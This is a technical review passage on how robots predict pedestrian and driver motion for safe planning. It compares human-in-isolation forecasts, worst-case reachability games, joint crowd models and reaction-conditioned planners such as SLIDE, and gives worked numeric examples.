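A human-in-isolation model needs only recordings of people walking with no robot nearby, whereas a reaction model needs data from encounters with a robot. Recordings without a robot are plentiful, and a ceiling camera can add to them every day. Engineers can train a human-in-isolation model before they have built the robot, keep it when they change the robot's shape or speed, and test it on new recordings without accounting for how a robot was driving.

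Leaving out reactions also reduces accuracy very little when the robot is a few metres away. In the corridor model, a person with $b = 0.3$ changes speed by about 0.02 metres per second when the robot is 4 metres away, but their speed varies at random by 0.1 metres per second. The reaction is larger than this random variation only when the robot is within about 1.7 metres. A robot that crosses a lobby and passes most people at three or four metres would gain almost nothing from forecasting how they react.

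Frequent replanning handles many of the remaining reactions. If the person steps towards the north wall to let the robot by, the next forecast starts from their new position, so the robot doesn't need to model why they moved.

The last argument is that a robot should not rely on people to move out of its way. A robot that predicts a person will step aside may drive at them, only for them to stay where they are. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) rules this out by assuming that the person does not react to the robot and making the robot responsible for keeping its distance at all times. If people do make way, the robot has more room than it planned for.

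### Predicting people from their goals

A model can leave out the robot's influence and still describe people well. *Planning-based Prediction for Pedestrians* (Ziebart, Ratliff and colleagues, 2009) assumes that people walk efficiently towards places they want to reach. Its method uses recorded walks to learn a cost function, which assigns costs to features of the surroundings, such as closeness to an obstacle. Because the costs are tied to features rather than locations, the model still works after someone moves the furniture, and even in a different building. If a trolley blocks half the corridor, the model can forecast a detour that nobody has recorded there.

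Many cost functions could explain the same walks, so the method needs a rule for choosing among the possible explanations. It uses the principle of maximum entropy. Among all the probability distributions over paths whose average features match those of the recorded walks, it picks the one that is otherwise least committed. Bajcsy (2022), in *Bridging Safety and Learning in Human-Robot Interaction*, derives the result:

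$$P(\xi) \propto e^{\lambda^T f(\xi)}$$

Here $\xi$ is a whole path, $f(\xi)$ is the vector of its features and $\lambda$ is the vector of learned weights, so $\lambda^T f(\xi)$ is the path's total reward. Each additional unit of reward makes a path $e$ (about 2.7) times as likely.

The same principle gives a rule for single steps. *Layered Hybrid Inverse Optimal Control* writes the probability of an action as proportional to $e^Q$, where $Q$ is the value of taking that action now and continuing from there. An ordinary planner would compute $Q$ using the maximum over later actions, which assumes that the person always takes the best one. This method replaces the maximum with a soft version, $\log \sum e^Q$, which allows for imperfect later actions too.

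Fisac and colleagues add a coefficient β, which gives the usual form of the *noisily rational* model:

$$P(u_H \mid x_H) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(x_H, u_H)}}{\sum_{u} e^{\beta Q(x_H, u)}}$$

At β = 0 the person picks steps at random, and as β grows they take the best step more reliably. In the maximum-entropy method, doubling every learned weight has the same effect as doubling β, so the size of the weights determines how reliably the person takes the best step. Neither $Q$ nor β depends on the robot, so this is a human-in-isolation model.

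Ziebart and colleagues use their forecasts to plan paths that balance the robot's travel time against disruption to pedestrians. A human-in-isolation model suits this task because a robot can only tell whether it is in someone's way if it knows where they would have gone without it.

### Widening the forecast when a person departs from it

People often do things that a goal-based model can't explain, such as walking around a spill the robot hasn't noticed or heading for a door that isn't on the robot's list of goals. Fisac and colleagues treat β as a measure of how well the model currently explains the person, and call it *model confidence*. Engineers usually read β as a measure of how rational the person is. The robot keeps a belief over about ten values of β and updates that belief with Bayes' rule after each observed movement.

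For example, in a version with two values, suppose the person's goal is far down the corridor and they take one-metre steps. The value of a step is minus the total distance they will walk if they take it, so a step to the side wastes about one metre and a step backwards wastes two.

| Step | Wasted distance | Probability if β = 0.5 | Probability if β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 0 m | 0.387 | 0.907 |
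| Left | 1 m | 0.235 | 0.045 |
| Right | 1 m | 0.235 | 0.045 |
| Back | 2 m | 0.143 | 0.002 |

The robot begins with equal belief in the two values. Three forward steps raise its belief in β = 3 to 93 percent. Then the person steps left, and the update is

$$b(\beta = 3) = \frac{0.928 \times 0.045}{0.928 \times 0.045 + 0.072 \times 0.235} \approx 0.71$$

A second step to the left brings it down to 32 percent. The two sidesteps together raise the robot's estimate of the chance that the person will do something other than walk straight on from 13 to 45 percent. The forecast is now wider, so the planner will leave more room. Once the person walks straight again, each forward step multiplies the odds on β = 3 by about 2.3, so the robot regains its confidence within a few steps. Fisac and colleagues also give older evidence less weight, because a model that fit someone well a minute ago may not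 fit them now.

This lets a human-in-isolation model handle some reactions that it cannot represent. The model cannot distinguish a sidestep to avoid the robot from one to avoid a spill, and the forecast widens in both cases. The robot then gives extra room to a person who has just made room for it, which is safe but inefficient. The method would miss a person who hurries straight past the robot towards their goal, because the direction of every step fits the model. Fisac and colleagues estimate walking speed separately, from a running average, so the robot would detect the change in speed only after it had begun.

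A test of the method used 48 walks by 16 people and a simulated quadcopter that planned for a collision probability of at most 1 percent. When people walked straight to a goal the robot knew about, inferring β made little difference over fixing it at 0.05 or 10. When people had to avoid a spill that the robot didn't know about, the robot that inferred β almost always kept a safe distance and reached its goal sooner than both fixed versions, which came closer to the person. When people walked to an unknown goal, all three robots kept similar distances, but the one that inferred β was several seconds faster.

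The researchers replayed recordings of these walks while the quadcopter flew, so the people in them couldn't react to it. The test supports the claim that β inference handles unexpected movement, but it can't measure what the robot loses by ignoring its own influence.

The safety calculation also relies on replanning. The chance of a collision somewhere along a path is hard to compute quickly, so the planner uses the highest chance at any single moment instead. That can be much too low. If the chance were an independent 0.8 percent at each of five moments, the chance over the whole path would be about 4 percent, but the planner would accept the path under a 1 percent limit. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation is optimistic and rely on the robot to replan as the risk becomes clearer.

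Bajcsy computed the shortest time in which a robot could learn that a person in a bookstore was not behaving as its model assumed. It ranged from 0.9 to 2.7 seconds, depending on where the person was standing. The corridor encounter lasts four seconds, so learning this could take up most of it.

### Planning against every likely action

A widened forecast still relies on the probabilities being about right. In *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion* (Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2019), the robot uses the probabilities only to discard those of the person's actions that fall below a threshold δ. It treats the remaining actions as equally possible and plans to avoid every place the person could reach through them.

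With the numbers above and δ = 5 percent, the robot that has seen three forward steps keeps the forward step (87 percent) and both sidesteps (6 percent each), and discards the backward step (1 percent). It now gives each sidestep as much weight as the forward step, so it wouldn't matter if the sidesteps' true probability were 30 percent instead of 6.

The set of likely actions changes as the robot learns. After the person sidesteps left twice, the robot gives a backward step a probability of about 10 percent and no longer excludes it. Bansal and colleagues include this learning in the forecast by treating the robot's belief as part of the state. Each possible step leads to a new position and a new belief, which determines which steps are likely next. The forecast therefore includes branches in which the person takes a step the robot didn't expect, and the robot then allows for a wider range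 of next steps.

In the main example, the robot believes that a person is heading for one of two goals, but the person walks straight between them. A conventional Bayesian forecast can put too little probability on the middle. The set of places the person could reach through likely actions includes the middle, and is much smaller than the set of all places the person could physically reach. But the robot ignores actions whose predicted probability is below a threshold. If the model gives a 1 percent probability to the person turning round at the sight of the robot, and that is below the threshold, the robot will not have planned for it.

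### Safety against every possible movement

Setting δ to zero removes that weakness. The robot then assumes nothing about what the person wants and plans for anything they are physically able to do. The simplest way to do this is to mark every place the person could reach and keep out of all of them. If people can move at up to 2 metres per second, the marked area after two seconds is a circle with a radius of 4 metres, which blocks the corridor completely.

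This is more cautious than it needs to be, because the robot will see which way the person goes and can respond. Bajcsy describes the standard way to account for this, which treats the encounter as a game between the robot and an adversary. The game uses a safety margin $\ell(x)$, for example the distance between the robot and the person minus half a metre, and a margin of zero or less counts as a failure. The robot tries to maximize the smallest margin over the encounter, and the adversary tries to minimize it.

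The *value function* $V_k(x)$ is the smallest margin that will occur from step $k$ onwards if both sides play perfectly. At the last step $T$ there is nothing left to decide, so $V_T(x) = \ell(x)$. The robot computes the earlier values by working backwards:

$$V_k(x) = \min\Big\{\ell(x),\; \max_{u_R} \min_{u_H} V_{k+1}\big(f(x, u_R, u_H)\big)\Big\}$$

For each of its possible actions $u_R$, the robot finds the human action $u_H$ that would be worst for it, then picks the $u_R$ with the best worst case. The outer minimum ensures that a large gap later cannot make up for a collision now. The human plays the adversary and has the advantage of responding after seeing the robot's action. In continuous time, this calculation becomes the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs partial differential equation.

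In the corridor, let $d$ be the gap in metres. The person can advance at 2 metres per second and the robot can retreat at 0.7, so in the worst case the gap closes by 1.3 metres each second. The value is $d - 0.5$ at the end, $d - 1.8$ one second earlier and $d - 3.1$ one second before that. Over four seconds it is $d - 5.7$. If the gap is wider than 5.7 metres, the person cannot cause a collision in the next four seconds, provided the robot retreats at full speed. A safety filter can therefore leave the planner in control until the gap shrinks to 5.7 metres, and then take over.

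The calculation needs the person's top speed but no reaction model. A reaction model would specify one human action for each situation and robot action. The minimum already covers all such actions, so the real outcome is at least as good as $V$. This holds whether the person is polite, is distracted, or reacts to robots in a way nobody has recorded.

The guarantee is hard to meet, however. Each extra second of planning adds 1.3 metres to the gap the robot needs, so in a corridor with no exits, a robot slower than people can never be safe indefinitely. Designers can avoid this problem by counting a contact as the robot's failure only if the robot is moving, since it can then always stop. Bajcsy considers the adversarial assumption sensible for an aircraft in strong wind but often too pessimistic around people, who rarely try to collide with robots. In one of her simulations, a car using the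 full worst-case calculation took unnecessary evasive action and abandoned a merge that the other driver was willing to allow.

### The frozen robot problem

The main objection to human-in-isolation models is that they can cause what Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, call the "freezing robot" problem. Once the surroundings are complex enough, the planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes pointless evasive movements. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, points out that a workable path usually exists.

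Uncertainty is an obvious possible cause. Forecasts spread out as they reach further ahead, and in a crowd they soon overlap and cover the floor. Some researchers therefore built more accurate models of individual walkers. Trautman describes a planner by Du Toit and Burdick that keeps the forecast from spreading, on the grounds that replanning will correct the errors. This approach works as long as the crowd leaves gaps.

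But better forecasts of this kind can't cure the problem in general. Trautman and Patel, in *Real Time Crowd Navigation From First Principles of Probability Theory*, set out the reason as an inequality:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{f_R} J(f_R \mid z_{1:T})\Big] \;\le\; J^*$$

Here $f_R$ is the robot's path, $J$ is its cost, including a penalty for collision risk, and $z_{1:T}$ is everything the robot will have observed by the end. The left side is the average cost for a robot that knows everyone's future path before it chooses its own. $J^*$ is the lowest average cost for a robot that has to learn as it goes, and it can't be lower than the left side. If the crowd is so dense that even the robot with perfect knowledge finds no acceptable path, better forecasts won't help.

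Suppose three people are walking abreast down the two-metre corridor. A perfect human-in-isolation forecast has them continuing abreast, as they would in an empty corridor. This leaves no room for the robot to pass, so it stops or backs away, even if the three would happily have moved into single file. The forecast is correct for a corridor without a robot, but the robot wrongly assumes that the people will follow the same paths whatever it does.

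Trautman and Krause's remedy is to forecast the robot and the people together. Trautman, Ma and colleagues, in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, use the following joint distribution:

$$p(f_R, f_1, \dots, f_n \mid z) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \psi(f_R, f_1, \dots, f_n)\; p(f_R \mid z) \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(f_i \mid z)$$

Each person has a separate forecast $p(f_i \mid z)$, and so does the robot, which the model treats as one more member of the crowd. The function ψ reduces the probability of any combination of paths in which two members come too close at the same moment, and $Z$ rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to one. The planner finds the most probable combination, carries out the first step of the robot's path, and repeats the process.

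Suppose separate forecasts give the three people in the corridor a 10 percent chance of making room and the robot a 95 percent chance of driving on to its goal. Let ψ be 0.01 if the robot drives into the row of people and 1 otherwise.

| Robot | People | Separate forecasts multiplied | Joint forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives on | Stay abreast | 0.855 | 6% |
| Drives on | Make room | 0.095 | 62% |
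| Waits | Stay abreast | 0.045 | 29% |
| Waits | Make room | 0.005 | 3% |

The most probable combination now has the robot driving on and the people making room, so the robot goes ahead. A planner using the separate forecasts would predict a 90 percent chance of conflict and wait.

The example also shows a weakness: the more strongly the designers have the robot favour its goal, the more co-operative the model makes people appear. If the robot's separate chance of driving on is 80 percent instead of 95, then in the most probable combination the robot waits. The forecast chance of the people making room falls from 65 to 35 percent, although nothing about the people has changed. Out of a related worry about conditional forecasts, Trautman and Patel reject a model in which everyone gives way to whatever path the robot takes. Such a model would treat the crowd as something the robot can control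 and make the robot dangerously aggressive. Their joint model reduces this danger by including people's own preferences, but its forecasts still depend on how strongly the designers weight the robot's preferences.

### The cafeteria trial

Trautman and colleagues tested the idea in a university cafeteria at lunchtime. Over about three months, a robot completed 488 runs across six metres of floor between a buffet, a pizza counter and a soda fountain. Overhead cameras tracked the customers, who were not following a script. Hardly anyone noticed the robot early on, so the team gave it a body about the size of a human torso, a tablet for a face and a sun hat.

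They compared two joint planners with a planner that used separate forecasts. Only one of the joint planners modelled the places people tended to walk to, as the separate planner did. They counted a run as unsafe if an operator stopped the robot because it had come within a metre of someone and neither was making progress towards avoiding the other. Runs were unsafe in 63 percent of 126 runs with separate forecasts, 28 percent of 89 runs with the basic joint planner, and 19 percent of 108 runs with the joint planner that modelled destinations.

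These percentages overstate the difference, because the joint planners ran more often in light crowds. The published counts for each level of crowding allow a correction. If the joint planners had faced the same mix of crowds as the separate planner, and kept their own failure rates at each level, about 32 percent of runs would have been unsafe for the planner with destinations and about 42 percent for the basic joint planner. So joint forecasting with destinations roughly halved the share of unsafe runs, rather than cutting it to less than a third. The correction is rough, because some levels had fewer than ten runs per planner.

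The correction also changes a secondary finding by Trautman and colleagues, that modelling co-operation matters more than modelling individuals well. After the correction, joint forecasting accounts for about 21 percentage points of the improvement and destinations for another 11, so the contribution from destinations is larger than in the raw figures.

The separate planner often failed because it avoided people too much. It found no safe path through the crowd, so it crept along the walls, where it could not steer precisely enough to be safe. A robot that ignores its influence on people can therefore create danger by trying to stay out of their way.

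However, the trial included another planner that left the robot's influence out of its model, and it had no unsafe runs. This *reactive planner* could only drive the robot straight ahead at up to 0.3 metres per second. It forecast people's movements half a second ahead, the time the robot needed to stop from full speed, and chose the highest safe speed. It completed no runs at average densities above 0.55 people per square metre. In denser crowds, the robot crawled or stood still until enough people had left. The least safe planner and the safest one both treated people as if they would not react to the robot, but they differed in what they did when they found no way through.

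Conditions in the cafeteria limit how far these results extend. The operator stayed within a few metres of the robot, which probably affected how people behaved, and signs at the doors warned people about the robot. Before the robot set off, the team also had data on where customers went. In the most crowded conditions, with people nearly shoulder to shoulder, all the autonomous planners that kept trying to advance failed regularly, so a robot can't always rely on people to co-operate.

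### What the replies achieve

Defenders of human-in-isolation models have three replies to the frozen robot problem, some better than others. Widening the forecast protects people when the model is wrong, but it makes freezing more likely. In the example with β, the robot becomes less confident just after someone steps aside, so it may stop in front of the gap they made.

Replanning works better, but only when people react early enough. If the three people in the corridor see the robot from eight metres away and start to form a single file, the next forecast will include their movement, and the robot can carry on. In a dense crowd, people may not make room until the robot moves towards them, which it won't do because its forecast shows no room. Replanning can't break this deadlock, because the crowd still hasn't moved when the robot makes each new forecast.

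The third reply is to accept the delay. For a hospital cart carrying linen, half a minute behind a group of visitors matters very little, and it is hard to justify any added risk to the visitors to avoid it. The argument is weaker for a car on a slip road, where stopping is itself dangerous. A delayed robot can also delay other people. Trautman and colleagues note that a robot that has stopped completely is hard to interpret, because nobody can tell whether it is waiting for them or switched off. A stopped robot also still influences people if they have to walk around it.

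A robot can still freeze when its planner models interaction. In a later comparison, Trautman and Patel found freezing in CADRL, a planner that learned collision avoidance by reinforcement learning. Another learned planner, SARL, did not freeze but collided too often for them to consider it fit for use.

Human-in-isolation prediction was still in use in 2026. Stratton and colleagues, for example, included it among the predictors they tested. Hu's belief-space filter, from the same year, discards unlikely movements from the worst-case game, an idea much like that of Bansal and colleagues.

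Pandya and colleagues measured the effect of leaving the robot's influence out of the model in 1,000 simulated trials of their shared-table task. A worst-case planner took 2.6 seconds on average and collided in 1.4 percent of trials. A planner with marginal predictions took 2.5 seconds and collided in 1.5 percent, while one that used reaction forecasts took 1.9 seconds and collided in 1.9 percent. Collisions were so rare that the differences in their rates could easily be due to chance, but the time saved is substantial.

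Worst-case planning, the strictest approach, also has a practical limit. Its guarantee applies only to the exact value function, which can't be computed for two jointed arms because the state has too many dimensions. Pandya and colleagues approximated it with a neural network, so even a robot that planned for every possible movement collided 14 times. Their simulated person was programmed to choose a different kind of object when the robot seemed to be going for the same kind, so the 0.6 or 0.7 seconds saved by forecasting reactions applies to a person who really does give way.

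## The case for planning on a predicted reaction

A robot can use the room that people would make for it if its planner puts their response inside the optimisation. For every movement the planner considers, it predicts how the person would respond and scores the two together:

$$\mathbf{u}_R^* = \arg\max_{\mathbf{u}_R} R_R\big(x, \mathbf{u}_R, \mathbf{u}_H^*(x, \mathbf{u}_R)\big)$$

Here $\mathbf{u}_R$ is a sequence of robot actions over the next few seconds, $R_R$ is the robot's total reward for that sequence, and $\mathbf{u}_H^*$ is the person's predicted response. A human-in-isolation model is the special case in which $\mathbf{u}_H^*$ is the same for every $\mathbf{u}_R$.

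Dragan describes the encounter as a two-player game in which each side has its own reward and a best move that depends on what the other does. She gives three reasons why the robot shouldn't try to solve the whole game. The computation is intractable. The game usually has several solutions, and the robot can't tell which one the person has in mind. And people don't go about everyday tasks by solving games. Planners therefore use a simpler model of the person.

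### Optimising through the response

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, assume that a driver takes the robot car's plan as given and chooses whatever is best for themselves:

$$\mathbf{u}_H^*(x, \mathbf{u}_R) = \arg\max_{\mathbf{u}_H} R_H(x, \mathbf{u}_R, \mathbf{u}_H)$$

They learn the driver's reward $R_H$ from recorded driving, much as Ziebart and colleagues learned a cost function from recorded walks. The reward's features include speed, lane position and closeness to other cars.

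The corridor shows what this changes. Suppose the robot and the person are both in the middle, and both would like to pass with a metre between their centres. The robot can move $r$ metres towards the south wall and the person can move $h$ metres towards the north wall. Both dislike moving, and both dislike a narrow gap three times as much:

$$R_R = -r^2 - 3(1-r-h)^2, \qquad R_H = -h^2 - 3(1-r-h)^2$$

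The person's best response is $h^* = 0.75(1-r)$, so they make up three quarters of whatever clearance the robot leaves short of one metre. If the robot assumes that the person will walk straight on, it moves 75 centimetres and the person then moves 19, so they pass 94 centimetres apart. If it plans on the person's response, it moves only 16 centimetres and the person moves 63, which reduces the distance between them to 79 centimetres.

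In this example a formula gives the person's response. For a driver who is steering and braking over several time steps there is no such formula, and finding the response means solving a second optimisation inside the first. The planner also needs to know how the response would change if it altered its own plan slightly. Sadigh and colleagues obtain this from the fact that the gradient of $R_H$ is zero at the driver's optimum. Differentiating that condition with respect to the robot's plan gives

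$$\frac{\partial \mathbf{u}_H^*}{\partial \mathbf{u}_R} = -\left[\frac{\partial^2 R_H}{\partial \mathbf{u}_H^2}\right]^{-1} \frac{\partial^2 R_H}{\partial \mathbf{u}_H\, \partial \mathbf{u}_R}$$

In the corridor the two second derivatives are −8 and −6, so the slope is −0.75. For every extra 10 centimetres the robot moves, the person moves 7.5 centimetres less. The planner adds this indirect effect to the direct one:

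$$\frac{dR_R}{d\mathbf{u}_R} = \frac{\partial R_R}{\partial \mathbf{u}_R} + \frac{\partial R_R}{\partial \mathbf{u}_H}\,\frac{\partial \mathbf{u}_H^*}{\partial \mathbf{u}_R}$$

A planner that leaves out its influence on the person uses only the first term. A planner that uses both terms can improve its plan step by step in close to real time, although it finds only the best plan near its starting point. Passing someone on the left and passing them on the right are separate optima, so the starting point can determine which side the robot takes.

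Sadigh and colleagues found that the car produced manoeuvres nobody had programmed. It merged in front of a driver to make them slow down, and at an intersection it backed up slightly to get the other driver to go first. Drivers in a simulator responded broadly as planned.

Influence can also benefit the person. In a handover task that Dragan describes, a person takes an object from a robot and puts it down somewhere else. People tend to choose the grip that is most comfortable at the handover, even if they then have to twist their arm or change their grip to put the object down. The robot predicts which grip the person would choose for each way it could hold out the object, and presents the object so that the comfortable grip also works at the destination.

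The driving method uses the same learned reward for every driver and keeps it fixed while the car drives. This is certainty-equivalent planning, in which the planner treats its best estimate as the truth, so learning about the driver has no value in the plan. The car will misjudge a driver who never brakes for merging cars, even if that driver has just refused to let someone else in.

### Whether the person knows the plan

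A driver can respond to the robot's plan only if they know what it is. Sadigh and colleagues argue that over a short horizon a driver can extrapolate it from what the car is doing. To estimate how short the horizon must be, suppose two cars are side by side at the same speed, and one holds that speed while the other accelerates at 2 metres per second squared. After half a second their positions differ by 25 centimetres, which hardly matters, but the gap grows to 2.25 metres after 1.5 seconds and 25 metres after 5 seconds.

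Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues (2018) also make this objection in *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*. They further object that the best-response model assumes drivers treat the robot's path as fixed, so it cannot represent drivers who try to change that path. Real drivers sometimes do this by speeding up to close a gap because they expect the other car to drop back.

A merge shows why these errors could make a car aggressive. Each cell in the table lists the robot's reward first and the driver's second.

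| | Driver makes room | Driver keeps speed |
|---|---|---|
| Robot merges ahead | 4, −1 | −20, −20 |
| Robot waits | −1, −2 | 0, 0 |

A driver who knows that the robot will merge loses 1 by making room and 20 by keeping their speed, so they make room. The robot plans on that response and merges. But if the driver has to guess, and thinks the chance of a merge is below about 9.5 percent, they do better to keep their speed, and the two cars are then on course to collide. The best-response model assumes the driver fully knows every plan the robot considers, so any merge looks safe to the planner as long as the driver would rather brake than crash and has room to brake.

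### Who moves first

Game theorists call the arrangement in Sadigh and colleagues' planner a *leader-follower* or Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a plan and the other responds to it. In a *simultaneous* game, neither player sees the other's choice first. The usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of plans in which neither player could do better by changing only their own. In the corridor, the robot and the person each move 43 centimetres at the equilibrium. When the robot was assumed to lead, it moved 16 centimetres and the person moved 63. Their preferences are the same in both games, so the robot's advantage comes entirely from the assumption that it leads.

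The merge has two equilibria in which each side settles on one action. Either the robot merges and the driver makes room, or the robot waits and the driver keeps their speed. Solving the simultaneous game doesn't determine which will happen. The leader-follower model removes this ambiguity by assuming who yields, which the robot and the driver are still trying to settle. It selects the first equilibrium if the robot leads and the second if the driver leads.

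Fisac and colleagues weaken the assumption. They divide the next five seconds into half-second steps. At each step, the driver sees the robot's current action and responds to it, and then both choose again from the resulting state. The robot still moves first within a step, but the driver doesn't need to know its whole plan. Each also considers what the other will do later, so a driver can speed up to make the robot drop back. The driver follows the noisily rational rule.

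The planner solves this game backwards from the last step. The full state of two cars has eight dimensions, which is too many for this calculation, so the game uses simplified vehicle motion. The solution gives each situation a value. A second planner, with realistic vehicle motion, plans half a second ahead and adds the value of the situation it would reach. In a simulated overtaking scenario, the robot car came up behind a slower car because this might pressure its driver to change lanes. When the driver stayed in the lane, the robot changed lanes and overtook. The method handles only one other driver at a time because the computation grows exponentially with the number of vehicles.

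*Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) warns that planners of this kind are starting to make cars more aggressive. Fisac and colleagues reply that solving the game need not make a car aggressive, since its behaviour depends on the objective the designer gives it. The merge example partly supports this reply, because a robot that weighted the driver's reward more than four times as heavily as its own would wait. But a courteous objective can't correct a wrong prediction. If the robot is certain that the driver will make room, its plan includes the driver's loss of 1 but leaves out the loss of 20.

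Christie and Losey (2025), in *Safe Interactions via Monte Carlo Linear-Quadratic Games*, keep the robot as the leader but drop the assumption that the person looks after their own interests. The robot commits to a plan, and the person responds with whatever is worst for the robot. In the merge example, the robot's worst payoff is −20 if it merges and −1 if it waits, so it waits. If it could see the driver's choice before making its own, its worst payoff would be 0. Committing first therefore lowers the robot's worst payoff by 1, and Christie and Losey argue that a safe robot has to plan for the lower payoff of −1.

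To keep the robot from becoming too cautious, the designer can limit the range of human actions that the planner considers. A narrower range makes the robot rely more on its predictions. However, it is hard to choose one range that suits every situation, because a person's likely actions depend on what the robot is doing.

### Learning responses from recorded encounters

The best-response model also predicts a single outcome. Suppose drivers in fact make room for 70 percent of merges and keep their speed whenever the robot waits. Merging then gives the robot an average of 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 20 = −3.2, and waiting gives it 0. Merging is worthwhile only if drivers make room more than 83 percent of the time. *Multimodal Probabilistic Model-Based Planning for Human-Robot Interaction* criticises best-response planning on these grounds and replaces the driver's reward with a neural network that learns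 the distribution of responses directly.

The training data came from 19 pairs of people in a driving simulator. In 1,105 trials, each pair had to swap lanes within 135 metres without talking. The researchers chose starting positions that left it unclear who should go first. When both cars had the same speed, the one in the left lane passed in front 38 percent of the time.

The network receives the movements of both cars so far and the next 1.5 seconds of one car's path. It returns a probability distribution over the other driver's acceleration and steering during those 1.5 seconds. The distribution can have several peaks, such as one for braking and one for speeding up. The history lets the network pick up signs of a driver's style or attention, which a reward that depends only on the current state can't do.

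When the robot drives, its own candidate plan replaces the first car's path. The planner considers 4,096 candidates, which are all the combinations of eight possible actions in each of four successive 0.3-second windows. It draws 16 possible human responses to each candidate and averages the costs, then draws 1,024 responses to each of the best 32 for a more precise estimate. If a driver would make room 80 percent of the time, an estimate of that figure has a standard error of 10 percentage points with 16 samples and 1.25 with 1,024. The whole process simulates nearly 100,000 responses in about a quarter of a second.

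In one trial with a human driver, the robot started to move across because it predicted that the driver would yield. The driver kept accelerating, so the robot braked and let them pass. In another situation, the model predicted that hard acceleration would make the driver slow down, but the robot waited because waiting had a lower expected cost.

This approach doesn't assume that people are rational, but it needs much more data than the best-response model, and the robot can't anticipate behaviour that isn't in the data. A learned reward may still give a sensible forecast in a new situation, because a driver who dislikes collisions will probably dislike them there too.

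Tolstaya and colleagues built a conditional predictor for traffic that forecasts in a single pass through the network instead of step by step. They also use the difference between conditional and marginal forecasts to decide which road users deserve attention. A car surrounded by twenty others can't work through every response to every plan, but it can concentrate on the few drivers whose forecasts change most when its own plan does, and treat the rest as if it had no effect on them. The same difference also helps find recorded encounters in which a driver's expectations turned out wrong, which are potentially dangerous. All such predictors learn from what people did alongside the plans that others happened to follow, which may not show what people would do if the robot chose a plan.

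### Reaction forecasts inside a worst-case game

SLIDE (Safely Leveraging Influence in Dynamic Environments), the planner that Pandya and colleagues built for their shared-table task, combines a learned conditional predictor with a game against an adversary. It uses the predictor to decide which human actions are plausible, then prepares for the worst of them.

The predictor describes the person's next second of movement as several possible behaviours, each with a probability. SLIDE discards behaviours whose probability is below a threshold ε. For each remaining behaviour, it collects the sufficiently likely movements and finds the range of forces they involve. Together these ranges make up the set of actions $\mathcal{U}_H(\mathbf{u}_R)$ that the adversary may use, which depends on the robot's plan. Suppose the robot plans to take a bottle, and the predictor gives the person a 90 percent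 chance of reaching for a mug and an 8 percent chance of reaching for the bottle too. With ε at 5 percent, the robot has to prepare for both. If a different plan reduces the chance of the person reaching for the bottle to 3 percent, the robot only has to prepare for them reaching for the mug.

The game then has the following value:

$$V(x_e) = \max\Big\{g(x_e),\; \min\big\{\ell(x_e),\; \min_{u_R}\max_{u_H \in \mathcal{U}_H(\mathbf{u}_R)} V(x_e^+)\big\}\Big\}$$

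The function $g$ is positive when the arms collide, and $\ell$ is zero or less when the robot has reached an object. If $V$ is zero or less, the robot can reach an object without a collision, whatever the person does within the predicted range. The state is $x_e$, and the state one step later is $x_e^+$. As in Hu's belief-space filter, the state includes the robot's belief, which here consists of the predicted behaviours and their probabilities. Because the state includes this belief, the robot can plan for the possibility that its attempt to influence the person fails and the forecast changes.

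The combined state has 39 dimensions, so Pandya and colleagues approximate the solution with reinforcement learning. In simulation, a robot and an adversary limited to the predicted range practise against each other. Training took 61 hours, compared with 28 for a version with marginal predictions and 5 for a worst-case planner with no prediction model.

The table below gives the full results of 1,000 trials with each planner. Trials ended after 15 seconds, and timeouts are trials that ended in neither a collision nor success.

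| Planner | Collisions | Timeouts | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety measures | 28.5% | 0% | 3.5 s |
| Hand-tuned safety filter | 19.1% | 28.6% | 8.9 s |
| Worst-case game | 1.4% | 1.6% | 2.6 s |
| Game with marginal predictions | 1.5% | 0.5% | 2.5 s |
| SLIDE | 1.9% | 0% | 1.9 s |

SLIDE's true collision count could be anywhere from about 6 fewer to 16 more per thousand trials than the worst-case planner's, but the time it saved is about ten times the standard error. The worst-case planner also failed to reach any object in time in 16 trials, which never happened with SLIDE. The safety filter's poor result is weak evidence about filters in general, because the hand-tuned version ignored the limits on the arms' strength.

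In one example, SLIDE reached straight for a bottle, and the person switched from that bottle to a mug after 1.2 seconds. From the same starting point, the planner with marginal predictions headed for the nearest object and waited for the person to move out of the way.

Comparing predictions that use the robot's plan with marginal predictions, which don't, shows how much the plan improves prediction. Pandya and colleagues separated the moments around a change in the person's goal, 2,457 of 14,000, from the rest. Conditioning on the plan reduced the error in the predicted final position from 0.40 to 0.30 around goal changes and from 0.07 to 0.04 at other moments.

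The conditional predictor narrowed the range of human actions by only 5 to 8 percent around a change of goal, but by more than 40 percent at other moments. This is probably because the robot's plan often shows that the person has no reason to change their mind, whereas a marginal predictor has to keep allowing for a change. Much of SLIDE's speed may therefore come from identifying when the robot's influence on the person won't matter.

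Pandya and colleagues also tested SLIDE with people who broke the predictor's assumptions. With a stubborn person who never changed their goal, the robot collided in 1.8 percent of trials and took 2.0 seconds, almost the same as before. The planner still accounted for a person who kept the same goal, because that behaviour usually remained within the predicted range. With an adversarial person who always went for the robot's apparent goal, collisions doubled to 3.8 percent, a statistically significant increase. The predictor was trained only on people who avoided the robot's choice, so this person's actions sometimes fell outside the predicted range. Pandya and colleagues did not report results for the worst-case planner with the same person, so it isn't clear how many of the extra collisions come from relying on predictions.

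### People who do not react

A stubborn person in a simulation follows a fixed rule, but a real one may be looking at a phone or may think that avoiding a collision is the robot's job. Amiri and Hosseinzadeh (2025), in *Safe and Efficient Robot Action Planning in the Presence of Unconcerned Humans*, have the robot work out whether it is dealing with such a person. They assume that people choose their next few movements to minimise a cost, which with its first two weights left out is

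$$\sum_k \Big( \lVert x_H(k) - x_G \rVert^2 + \lVert u_H(k) \rVert^2 + \kappa\, \theta_3\, e^{-\theta_4 d(k)} \Big)$$

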